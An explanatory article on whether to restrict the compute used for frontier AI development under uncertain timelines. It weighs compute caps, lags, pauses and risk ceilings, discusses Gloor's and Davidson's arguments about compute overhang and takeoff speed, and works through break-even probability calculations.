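# Expected-value reasoning about restricting AI compute under uncertain timelines

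## What does it mean to restrict AI compute, and what is being weighed?

A compute restriction is a rule that limits how much computing power may go into making artificial intelligence (AI) more capable. It might cap the size of a training run, reserve part of a company's chips for other work, or temporarily halt the development of stronger models. Supporters want time to study how advanced systems behave and to build safeguards before the systems become too powerful to correct. Opponents argue that a restriction would delay new medicines and economic growth, and many of them doubt that the danger is close enough to justify the delay. Nobody knows when the most powerful systems would arrive without a limit, so any decision about one is a bet, and expected-value reasoning is a way to work out whether that bet is worth taking.

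### Compute, and why governments can reach it

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run AI models. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, though analysts also measure it in money. The totals get very large. Performing 10²⁷ operations would take about 32,000 years on one chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or a little under four months on 100,000 such chips working together.

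Developers use this compute in three main ways. Training uses huge amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers (its "weights") until its outputs improve. Inference is running a finished model, for paying customers or for the company's own staff. Research experiments are mostly smaller runs that test whether a new method works before developers commit a full training run to it. These uses have started to overlap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, observed in August 2026 that each recent release of new models had led to AI taking on more of the research tasks that people used to do. Inference inside a company can therefore also make the next model more capable, and a rule that covers only training runs will not apply to it.

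Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that it is the easiest of the three for governments to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Regulators can measure compute by counting chips and the hours they run. A handful of firms dominate the key steps of chip production, so rules need to cover only a few companies. The paper also identifies limits to this approach: better algorithms get more out of the same chips, some dangerous narrow models need little compute, and firms have a strong incentive to look for ways around restrictions.

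### The forms a restriction can take

The simplest restriction is a fixed cap on the size of training runs, such as a law that would forbid any single run of more than 10²⁷ FLOP. One enforcement method that Sastry and colleagues discuss is physically limiting the connections between chips, so that nobody can link enough of them for a run above the cap. A fixed cap becomes more restrictive each year because developers would otherwise have moved to larger runs, though better algorithms reduce this effect by getting more out of the same compute.

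A cap that rises every year is less restrictive. Suppose developers would make their largest training run four times bigger each year without a cap, and the law sets a cap that doubles each year. After three years, the largest run would be 64 times its original size without the cap and eight times with it. Under the cap, developers would reach the 64-fold run in year six instead of year three.

Other designs regulate how a company divides its compute rather than the size of its training runs. The best-developed example is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The paper sets out four options for American regulators. One would require each company building the most capable ("frontier") models to devote at least 70 percent of its compute to inference for outside customers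 and at least 25 percent to safety research. At most 5 percent would remain for making models more capable.

A regulator cannot easily tell safety research from capabilities research, and much real work is a mixture. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the safety share, so that a company using it for capabilities work would pay for research that benefits its competitors. The group's modelling still assumes that the safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective capabilities share to 10 percent. The customer share also leaves a loophole, since companies could learn from the data that customers generate. They would have to agree not to train on that data or buy AI-generated data from outside. The group would start the safety share at around 5 percent and raise it once the publication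 rules were shown to work.

The AI Futures Project suggests a lag as an alternative to the shares, and advises regulators to pick one of the two. Under a lag, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This restricts which models may run on research compute, but doesn't reduce the amount of that compute. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each model helps to build a better one. A lag is politically useful because it holds back progress most where the loop would have been fastest, so people who think the loop is weak should expect to lose little by accepting it.

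Some lags are much shorter. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has recommended 60 to 90 days, but his company has adopted 14. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure on the labs to keep pace with one another and satisfy investors.

A temporary pause is the bluntest of the group's four options and the quickest to set up. Regulators could impose one by raising the customer share to 100 percent. Companies would keep selling access to existing models but would have to leave any chips they didn't need for that idle. The AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap with two weaknesses: companies might generate training data in advance for use after the pause, and human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. In its longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China pause frontier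 research together. Semafor describes a halt of a couple of years during which existing models keep driving economic growth, provided there are enough new data centres to run them.

Governments can also limit the supply of chips. The Institute for Progress wants tighter American controls on chip-making equipment and fewer gaps in the controls on AI chips. These measures are meant to restrict foreign competitors and lengthen the American lead, so that the United States has more time to manage the risks. A supply limit at home would look more like the recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which the Institute considers a badly designed response because it would hold back useful applications of AI along with the dangerous research.

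The last of the AI Futures Project's options would cap risk directly instead of compute. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the company would have to stay below a ceiling, for instance 1 percent a month. A company could then move faster by adopting a safer method, whereas a limit on compute share would apply equally to careful and careless developers. But the system depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies would pressure them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a firm it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best system if run well, but expects it to need the most preparation.

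### Timelines, catastrophe and expected value

Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or to take control from humans. Supporters of limits most fear a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, through extinction or a permanent loss of control over its future. It is hard to say when such a catastrophe would have happened. The AI Futures Project points out that a late marker, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, is more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on.

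In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which TAI would arrive without restrictions. One person might put 30 percent on arrival before 2030, 30 percent on the 2030s and 40 percent on later or never. Forecasters often quote only the median, the date by which they think TAI is as likely as not to have arrived. This leaves out information that matters a good deal here, since two people who share a median of 2035 can give very different probabilities of arrival by 2028.

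Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts from 2027 to 2030 for the full automation of software engineering, a milestone on the way to TAI, and each is quite unsure. Some think aggressive limits today would clearly be good in expectation, while others rate them as neutral or weakly good. The group attributes this disagreement partly to their different forecasts.

Whether a choice is "good in expectation" depends on its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for $2 million. Over the barrier's lifetime, there is a 5 percent chance of a flood that would do $100 million of damage, which the barrier would prevent. Without the barrier, the expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million. With it, the town loses $2 million for certain, so building is $3 million better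 in expectation, even though there is a 95 percent chance that the barrier will never be needed. If the chance of a flood were 1 percent, the expected damage would be $1 million, and building the barrier would be a mistake.

Now suppose that a reservoir already under construction upstream will prevent half of those floods anyway. The barrier would then prevent only the other half, so its expected benefit drops from $5 million to $2.5 million, leaving little reason to build it.

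Every claim about the effect of a compute limit is also a comparison with what would have happened without it. Sometimes developers would have slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks without being legally required to. A law requiring that same delay would have changed almost nothing at Anthropic, though it might have slowed a rival. Without a limit, governments might also adopt a different rule later. The Institute for Progress warns that if serious harms appear while governments are unprepared, public pressure could produce a cruder rule, and a careful limit might then deserve credit for preventing it.

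The expected value of limiting compute is much harder to estimate than that of building a flood barrier. Towns can use records of past floods, but there are no past arrivals of TAI to learn from, so the probabilities have to come from models, trends and judgement. People also value the outcomes differently.

### The policy debate in late 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but it does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Institute for Progress found the word "pacing" too vague and proposed a conditional version. Officials would decide beforehand which kinds of automated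 research are dangerous, and companies that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety work. Progress under such a rule might still be much faster than it is today.

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, external evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. OpenAI's co-founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slowdown in September.

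The best-known opponent is David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that shield large firms from competition, because big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models cannot. He would rather rely on product liability than on government approval of models to keep developers in check, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. His cost argument applies more to audits and paperwork than to a compute cap, which could be set far above what any small firm uses for training. But some safety advocates would not want to exempt small models, since users can download and alter them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police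 itself when the company calling for restraint is in the lead.

People would still dispute who should write the rules even if everyone agreed on the size of the danger. The value of a limit also depends on what it would gain if TAI is near and what it would lose if TAI is far off. Lukas Gloor argued in May 2023 that these gains and losses depend on whether TAI arrives while spending on compute is still rising fast.

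## Why does it matter whether transformative AI arrives while compute spending is still rising fast?

A training run's compute equals what the developer spends on it times the compute each dollar buys. Chips improve year after year, but spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so the largest training runs will eventually stop growing as fast as they do now.

### Two phases of growth

*Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) distinguishes a ramp-up phase from a ramped-up phase. During the ramp-up phase, developers spend more on their largest training runs each year and also get more compute per dollar. The ramped-up phase begins once a training run costs as much as the leading developer is willing to pay. After that, training compute grows mainly because chips get cheaper or better, and to a small extent because the world economy grows.

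Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today, that cost triples every year until it reaches $81 billion, and a dollar buys 40 percent more compute each year. Training compute then grows 4.2-fold a year for four years, reaching about 311 times today's level. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, so another 4.2-fold increase takes more than four years instead of one.

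Suppose also that algorithms do not improve and that TAI requires 100 times as much compute as today's largest run. TAI would then arrive after 3.2 years, during the ramp-up, which makes this an early world. The final tenfold increase in compute before TAI would take 1.6 years. If TAI instead requires 10,000 times today's compute, it would arrive after 14.3 years, and the final tenfold increase would take 6.8 years. People in this late world would have about four times as long to study systems close to TAI.

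The two phases closely follow a model that Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Gloor cites the model in the memo and gave feedback on it. Davidson calculates the "effective compute" of the largest training run by multiplying the quality of its algorithms, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Spending on the run is the world's total spending on AI compute multiplied by the share that goes into that run. Davidson guessed in 2023 that developers could still raise this share by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The share can rise quickly until it reaches a cap. After that, spending on the run grows only as fast as the world's total, which he expected to double about every three years.

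Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, on which Davidson built, already assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow by only 3 percent a year once it reached about $200 billion.

Davidson measured the speed of takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. This period begins somewhat earlier than takeoff defined as the passage from AI that automates AI research to AI far beyond the best experts. His best guess was that going from 20 percent of tasks to all of them would take 10,000 times more effective compute, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

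He also found that takeoff is faster when full automation is easier to reach. One reason is that the gap can't be larger than the whole distance from today's systems to full automation. The other is that developers would still be using a small share of the world's chips for their largest run, so they could cross much of the gap just by using more chips. If TAI arrives early, the last stretch therefore also tends to go by quickly, which leaves even less time to prepare.

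### Why faster progress now might mean a slower takeoff later

The argument against restriction that Gloor takes most seriously starts from the same model. If developers reach their spending limit while AI is still fairly weak, nobody can later quickly make a training run a hundred times bigger just by spending more. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls the room for such a jump "overhang", meaning how far the leading developers could raise capabilities in a short time if nothing held them back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which favours short timelines partly because they should leave a smaller compute overhang and so make a slower takeoff more likely.

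Gloor offers a thought experiment on the opponents' behalf, in which someone spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years before it appeared. AI would be more capable today, but alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would have had those extra years with a model worth studying. We might well prefer that world to ours. Gloor grants that the argument has some merit but sees two differences from the present. Nobody in 2023 could be sure that further scaling would stop short of TAI. GPT-3 was also unusually informative because it helped confirm which approach to AI would work, and the next model might not teach researchers as much.

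To see what opponents are worried about, suppose a government freezes spending on the largest run at $1 billion for ten years, then lets it triple every year, as it would have without the freeze.

| Hypothetical case | TAI arrives after | The final tenfold increase takes |
|---|---|---|
| Early world, no freeze | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Early world, ten-year freeze | 10.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Late world, no freeze | 14.3 years | 6.8 years |
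| Late world, ten-year freeze | 14.3 years | 1.8 years |

In the early world, the freeze helps greatly by delaying TAI by more than seven years. In the late world, spending catches up just in time, so the freeze doesn't delay TAI at all. It does serious damage there by shortening the final approach from nearly seven years to less than two.

A shorter freeze does much less damage. A three-year freeze would delay TAI by 2.3 years in the early world and change neither figure in the late one, because spending would still hit its ceiling before compute came within a factor of ten of what TAI requires. Researchers in the late world would lose some time with stronger models but wouldn't face a faster takeoff. So the opponents' argument is strongest against a restriction long enough to push the ramp-up into the dangerous period. That assumes spending resumes at its old pace when the limit ends, which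 is a separate dispute.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* supports a similar conclusion with a toy model in which takeoff begins when spending, hardware and algorithms together reach a fixed level of capability. If spending would have reached its maximum by then anyway, investing earlier doesn't change the speed of takeoff, though it gives researchers more capable models to study for longer. A commenter objected that the pool of money isn't fixed. Global spending on AI chips keeps doubling every couple of years, the commenter argued, so developers who scale up quickly leave the overhang less time to grow. If that is right, going faster now does somewhat more good in worlds where transformative AI arrives late than the model implies.

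### The dilemma for opponents of restriction

Gloor replies that all of this helps only if TAI comes after the ramp-up. If it comes during the ramp-up, developers still have plenty of room to scale when it arrives, so faster progress now mainly brings TAI forward and changes takeoff slightly, if at all. In the hypothetical early world, tripling today's spending would bring TAI nine months closer, and the final tenfold increase would still take 1.6 years.

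The toy model gives a worse result than Gloor's for this case. A developer who reaches the threshold by spending more gets there with less progress in algorithms, which leaves more improvements to find. The bigger supercomputer can also run more copies of the AI to search for them. When the model's developers used up their room for spending three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff roughly doubled. The post describes its numbers as illustrative rather than predictive, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

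According to Gloor, opponents of restriction must therefore either believe that TAI is too far away for developers to reach during the ramp-up, or accept that worlds where it arrives early will probably end in ruin. In the second case, they must argue that going faster now does enough good in worlds where TAI arrives late to outweigh that harm.

Gloor thinks the first option requires more confidence in long timelines than anyone can justify. He cited a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, for the date of the first "weakly general" AI. That is an easier milestone than TAI, so he also cited Davidson's model, which gave a roughly 70 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years if training requirements were fairly low. He also reported that some researchers saw a significant chance that TAI would need only a few changes to the design of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model,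 and a few more orders of magnitude of compute.

This was thin support for a claim that TAI was near. The 70 percent figure comes from Davidson's companion post to his report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. It applies if the median estimate for training AI that can do all cognitive work is about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's own median was 10³⁶, or 100,000 times more, which lowers the chance of a takeoff under three years to about 50 percent. But Gloor only had to show that nobody could be confident TAI was far off, and an uncertain forecast is enough for that. He admitted that he was no domain expert and that some experts might have good reasons to reject the short-timeline story.

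Gloor regards the second option as more respectable because it requires weighing gains against losses. To justify it, worlds where transformative AI arrives late would have to go much better without a restriction than with one. He is sceptical mainly because he thinks slowing down too late can't be undone, while slowing down too early might still turn out fine.

Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that in scenarios where humanity needs restraint to survive, the opponents' position amounts to "our plan is to die". That fairly describes what the policy would mean in those scenarios, but it doesn't show that the policy is wrong. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that these scenarios have to be traded off against others in which restraint makes things worse. The lesser-evil argument could still succeed if late worlds are far more likely and a restriction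 would do real harm in them. Gloor's memo doesn't include a calculation of how likely they would have to be.

### Are the two phases really distinct?

In the hypothetical example, growth falls overnight from 4.2-fold a year to 1.4-fold. Davidson estimates a smaller drop. Leaving aside any help from AI itself, he estimates that the effective compute of the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first and then about two-and-a-half-fold. The later rate stays that high because the world keeps buying more chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. Takeoff would still be slower if transformative AI arrived late rather than early, but the difference would be smaller than the phrase "ramped-up" suggests.

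The ceiling on compute spending, which Davidson put at about 1 percent of world GDP, would also rise if AI made the economy grow faster. Companies can also expand the supply of chips. *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* objects that Altman's plans to do so would increase the compute overhang, after he had defended developing AI quickly as a way to reduce it. The post's author later pointed out that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

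Spending might also stop rising for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frontier training runs already cost about $500 million each, and companies may sharply reduce their investment if revenue disappoints. Growth in training compute, which has been about fivefold a year, would then slow greatly. This would look from the outside like the start of the ramped-up phase, but it would lack the feature that opponents value, because there would still be room for sudden scaling. Developers would have stopped well short of what they could afford, and one impressive new model might bring investors back.

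### Does training compute set the speed of takeoff?

Gloor's two phases describe only the size of training runs. If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, takeoff could be fast even after spending has levelled off. Davidson's full model includes this effect. In its median results, when full automation is ten years away, the quality of algorithms doubles every 2.9 years and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 3.1 years. With one year to go, these doubling times fall to 0.2 and 0.3 years. Automation shortens the whole takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

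If this is right, the opponents' argument is much weaker. They want developers to use up the room for extra spending early, so that growth is slow when AI becomes dangerous. But growth would speed up again at that point, regardless of earlier spending. If transformative AI arrives late, a finished spending ramp-up would still make its arrival safer, though perhaps not by much.

The same point is also a problem for supporters of restriction. A cap on training runs still lets a company run AI researchers on its chips and acquire more chips. In the takeoff model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), installed compute keeps growing whatever a lab does, so a lab that pauses has more compute when it reaches each later level of capability. The potential for a sudden acceleration then depends on all the company's chips as well as the budget of its largest training run, and it can keep growing if a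 restriction covers only that budget.

Gloor wrote that algorithms would keep improving even under perfect compute restrictions, so nobody could halt AI one step short of transformative AI and stay there for as long as safety research required. He concluded that the only way to gain more time is to start slowing down earlier. This is a reason not to wait for a clear warning before acting, but it also means that a compute restriction can delay transformative AI for only a limited time.

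### Would TAI during the ramp-up end badly?

The dilemma leaves out people who think that TAI could arrive soon and that humanity would probably cope. They don't have to believe in long timelines, and they aren't accepting ruin in early-TAI worlds as a lesser evil, because they don't expect ruin there. Gloor assumes that early TAI would likely be ruinous, since developers would be exploring ever larger models without a convincing plan for alignment. Carlsmith also assumes that loss of control is a serious possibility.

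The decision depends on how much a restriction would reduce the danger. Suppose one person thinks early TAI would carry a 50 percent chance of ruin, and that a restriction would cut this to 30 percent. A second thinks it would cut the chance from 5 percent to 4. A third is sure that early TAI means ruin with or without a restriction. The first person has a strong reason to support the policy, and the second has a much weaker one. The third has no reason to support it on these grounds, although a delay would still give people more years to live.

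### What if TAI arrives gradually?

The discussion so far has treated TAI as arriving on a particular date. Gloor recognises that many people instead expect a "soft takeoff", in which AI becomes steadily more capable without a sudden jump. A transition that lasts several years could begin during the ramp-up and finish after it, which makes the distinction between early and late worlds less clear.

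Gradual change gives opponents of restriction another argument. Systems that are useful but not yet dangerous could help protect the world against the stronger ones that follow. Developers would deploy them only in the sectors where they do most to improve humanity's position. Gloor associates this strategy, called "defense/deterrence/hardening", with *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022). On this view, a restriction that holds back the weaker systems also holds back the protection they could provide.

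Gloor answers first that he expects a sudden transition. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, giving only about a 6 percent chance of a substantial jump around the human level, meaning more than ten years' worth of progress at once. But gradual progress can still be fast. Even if AI improves continuously, Davidson gives a 15 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 60 percent chance that it lasts less than five. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. A gradualist who expects a one-year takeoff has very little time to build defences with weaker AI.

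His second answer holds even if takeoff is soft. He doubts that anyone would control the rollout. He expects AI assistants to spread everywhere quickly and speed everything up without making the world safer. They would first get good at the tasks that are easiest to automate, and he doesn't think those will include solving the hard core of alignment or helping governments cooperate. Carlsmith is more hopeful about handing alignment research to AI and thinks it could help a lot, but says the AIs doing it would need time too.

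Gloor also suggests that a restriction could make a careful rollout easier. A commission of experts could authorise larger training runs that it judged safe and important. A gradualist might well accept such a limit but still oppose a freeze that stopped developers from building the weaker systems gradualism relies on.

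## How confident in long timelines must one be for a restriction to be a mistake?

Gloor thinks that people who oppose a restriction because they believe TAI is far away need "strong confidence" that it is. We can calculate how confident they must be, as a percentage, from the gain from a restriction if TAI arrives early and the loss if it arrives late.

### The break-even confidence

Let p be the probability of an early world, in which TAI would arrive during the ramp-up if nobody restricted compute. The probability of a late world is 1 − p. Let B be the net gain from restricting in an early world, and let L be the net loss from restricting in a late world, for example through delayed medicines or a faster takeoff. B and L must be in the same units, and each is an average over the possible outcomes in that kind of world.

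The expected gain from restricting is p × B and the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Restricting is a mistake when the loss is larger:

(1 − p)L > pB

Adding (1 − p)B to both sides gives (1 − p)(B + L) > B. Dividing by B + L then gives the condition in terms of confidence:

1 − p > B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. People should oppose the restriction if they think a late world is more probable than that, and support it if they think it is less probable. The table shows how the break-even confidence changes with L when B is 10 units. The numbers in the table are invented, as are the values of B and L in the examples that follow.

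| Loss in a late world (L) | Break-even confidence in a late world | The same as odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 50% | even |
| 20 | 33% | 1 to 2 |

Opponents need strong confidence in long timelines only if L is small compared with B. If L is twice B, someone can think TAI will probably arrive during the ramp-up and still be right to oppose a restriction. Most real opponents could combine some confidence in long timelines with a lesser-evil argument. For example, a person who is only 60 percent sure of a late world should oppose a restriction if L is more than two-thirds of B.

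This makes the dispute as much about the ratio of B to L as about dates. In the earlier example, the pessimist expects a restriction to cut the chance of ruin in an early world from 50 percent to 30, and the optimist expects a cut from 5 percent to 4. If both think that restricting in a late world would do as much harm as adding one percentage point to the chance of ruin, the pessimist should support the restriction unless at least 95 percent sure of a late world, while the optimist should oppose it if more than 50 percent sure. They could therefore disagree about the policy even if they agreed on the probability of every arrival date.

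Posts and papers about pausing AI give some idea of how much people differ on the ratio of what a pause gains if timelines are short to what it loses if they are long. *Pausing AI is positive expected value* compares superintelligence in 2034, with a 50 percent chance of going well, against superintelligence in 2100, with a 70 percent chance. It values a good outcome at 10²⁶ dollars and the 66-year delay at 10²⁴, or 1 percent as much. If a good outcome in 2034 is worth 100 units, waiting gains 0.7 × 99 − 0.5 × 100, or 19.3 units. The post doesn't cover long timelines, but if a pause then lost the full 1 unit and made nobody safer, it would be a mistake only for someone more than 95 percent confident in long timelines.

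According to the post, no reasonable choice of numbers would change its conclusion. A commenter disputed this, partly because AI systems that replaced humanity might have lives of some value, which would make the bad outcome less bad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Most people alive today would die during a 66-year delay, so they would lose far more than 1 percent of what they stand to gain. Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting on this basis. The post's tiny L depends on counting the lives of enormous numbers of future people, which many opponents of a pause don't do.

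### A threshold that doctors already use

Doctors face the same kind of decision when they must choose whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probabilities of disease for doctors who could order a test first. Below the lower one they should withhold treatment, above the higher one they should treat without testing, and in between they should test. If no test is available, they should treat when the probability of disease is above a single threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If B is 10 and H is 5, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 33 percent. Equivalently, the doctor should withhold treatment when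 more than 67 percent confident that the patient is healthy.

The medical version of the formula can also double count a risk. It assumes that the value of each outcome stays the same whatever the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues explain that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment is supposed to prevent. For instance, doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot only once a new clot has appeared, so the risk of a clot enters the calculation both as the probability of disease and as part of the harm.

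People can easily make the same mistake with AI by counting one doubt twice. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance of an early world and that early TAI would go badly half the time. They could set p at 40 percent and average B over the good and bad cases. Or they could set p at 20 percent, the chance that TAI comes early and goes badly, calculate B for the bad cases alone, and count any losses from the restriction in the good cases on the other side of the comparison. But if they set p at 20 percent and also halve B because early TAI might go well, they make the restriction look half as valuable as it is.

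### When the gain or the loss is zero or negative

The formula assumes that B and L are both positive, but L could be close to zero if the restriction is short. In the earlier hypothetical case, a three-year freeze changed neither when TAI arrived in a late world nor how long the final approach took. L could even be negative if the restriction also does good in a late world, perhaps because governments learn to inspect data centres long before they need to. If L is zero or negative and B is positive, no amount of confidence in long timelines makes the restriction a mistake. Someone who is certain of a late world and thinks L is exactly zero would be indifferent to the restriction.

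B could also be zero or negative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while it already has dangerous models. The pause stops the hazard that comes with each advance to a stronger model (step hazard), but the existing models still add some danger every month (state hazard). The value of a month's pause is the later danger that the extra safety knowledge removes, minus the danger added by waiting. Suppose the monthly hazards still to come add up to 0.5, and a month of research would reduce that total by 2 percent, or 0.01. The pause is then worthwhile if waiting adds 0.004, but harmful if it adds 0.015.

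Bostrom warns more generally that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Gloor disagrees because he thinks that if badly implemented restrictions led to a poor outcome, the outcome probably wouldn't have been any better without them. That would be true if early TAI were almost certain to end in ruin anyway. It's less convincing for someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of avoiding ruin, since a rule that held back only the most careful developers could lower that chance.

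If B is zero or negative and L is positive, restricting is a mistake at any probability of a late world above zero, and also at zero if B is negative. If both are negative, confidence in long timelines becomes a reason to support the restriction. For example, a hastily written rule might disrupt safety work if TAI is a few months away, but leave governments with useful institutions if TAI is fifteen years away. If the harm in the early world is 2 units and the good in the late world is 1, the restriction is worth having only if the probability of a late world is above two-thirds.

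### How late is late?

So far L has been a single number, but it probably varies widely between late worlds. A restriction does the most harm if TAI would arrive soon after the ramp-up, because the limit can delay the fast growth in spending until the dangerous period. If TAI is forty years away, companies will have had decades to catch up, and governments will probably have rewritten the rule several times.

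To allow for this, let q be the probability that TAI would arrive soon after the ramp-up, in which case a restriction loses 5 units. Let r be the probability that TAI is so distant that the restriction hardly matters, in which case the loss is 0.5 units. The probabilities p, q and r add up to 1. Restricting is then worthwhile if 10p is greater than 5q + 0.5r.

| Early (p) | Soon after the ramp-up (q) | Distant (r) | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
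|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.75 | Restrict |
| 15% | 35% | 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | Don't restrict |
| 10% | 5% | 85% | 1.0 | 0.675 | Restrict |

Moving five percentage points of probability from the early world to the world soon after the ramp-up changes which choice is better. With r fixed at 50 percent, the two choices are equally good when p is about 18 percent. Few people could tell whether their own estimate of p was 15 or 20 percent.

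More surprisingly, the person in the bottom row should still support the restriction, despite being 90 percent confident that TAI won't arrive during the ramp-up, more than either of the others. Most of that 90 percent is in scenarios where the restriction would do little harm. A general belief that TAI is far off is therefore not enough to justify opposing the restriction. The case for opposition is strongest for someone who believes TAI will arrive after the ramp-up but early enough for the restriction to interfere with preparations.

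The small loss in distant worlds matters too, since those worlds can have a high probability. If that loss were 1 unit instead of 0.5, the expected loss in the top row would rise to 2.0 and cancel the gain. Someone who expects even weak AI to produce great medical benefits might think 1 unit is still too low.

### When only the average probability matters

Nobody knows p precisely. Suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be 10 percent or 50 percent. If B is 10 and L is 5, restricting loses 3.5 units in expectation at 10 percent and gains 2.5 at 50 percent, which averages to a loss of 0.5. Using the average p of 30 percent gives the same answer, because the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 3.5.

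The shortcut works because both terms of the formula rise or fall in proportion to p, as long as B and L stay fixed. It also assumes what decision theorists call the reduction of compound lotteries. According to *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019), this means a person should be indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries and a single lottery with the same overall chances. Someone who accepts this can be very unsure about p and still act on its average value.

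But officials can't pick whichever value they like. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting within a year. The mayor can't act as if it won't erupt just because that outcome is also credible. An official who hears that p is between 10 and 50 percent is no more justified in acting as if it were 10.

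Some people also dislike not knowing the odds, separately from any dislike of risk. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) treats acting on the average probability as the neutral attitude and ambiguity aversion as a departure from it. Denti and Pomatto, in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study a common way to represent this departure. The person works out an option's expected value under each candidate probability, applies a function to each value, and averages the results. Only the average p matters if the function is a straight line, but the spread of the candidate probabilities also matters if the function curves so that it penalises bad results more than proportionately.

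Suppose an early world is worth −20 without a restriction and −10 with one, and a late world is worth 0 without a restriction and −5 with one. These values keep B at 10 and L at 5. Squaring each expected loss is one way to penalise large losses.

| | Expected value if p is 10% | Expected value if p is 50% | Average | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −2 | −10 | −6 | 52 |
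| Restriction | −5.5 | −7.5 | −6.5 | 43.25 |

A neutral person would oppose the restriction because its average is slightly worse, while the averse person would support it because it avoids the very bad result at a p of 50 percent. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni similarly find that uncertainty between models of climate catastrophe justifies more effort to cut emissions. But the same aversion would count against a compute restriction if people were much less sure what it would do than what would happen without it.

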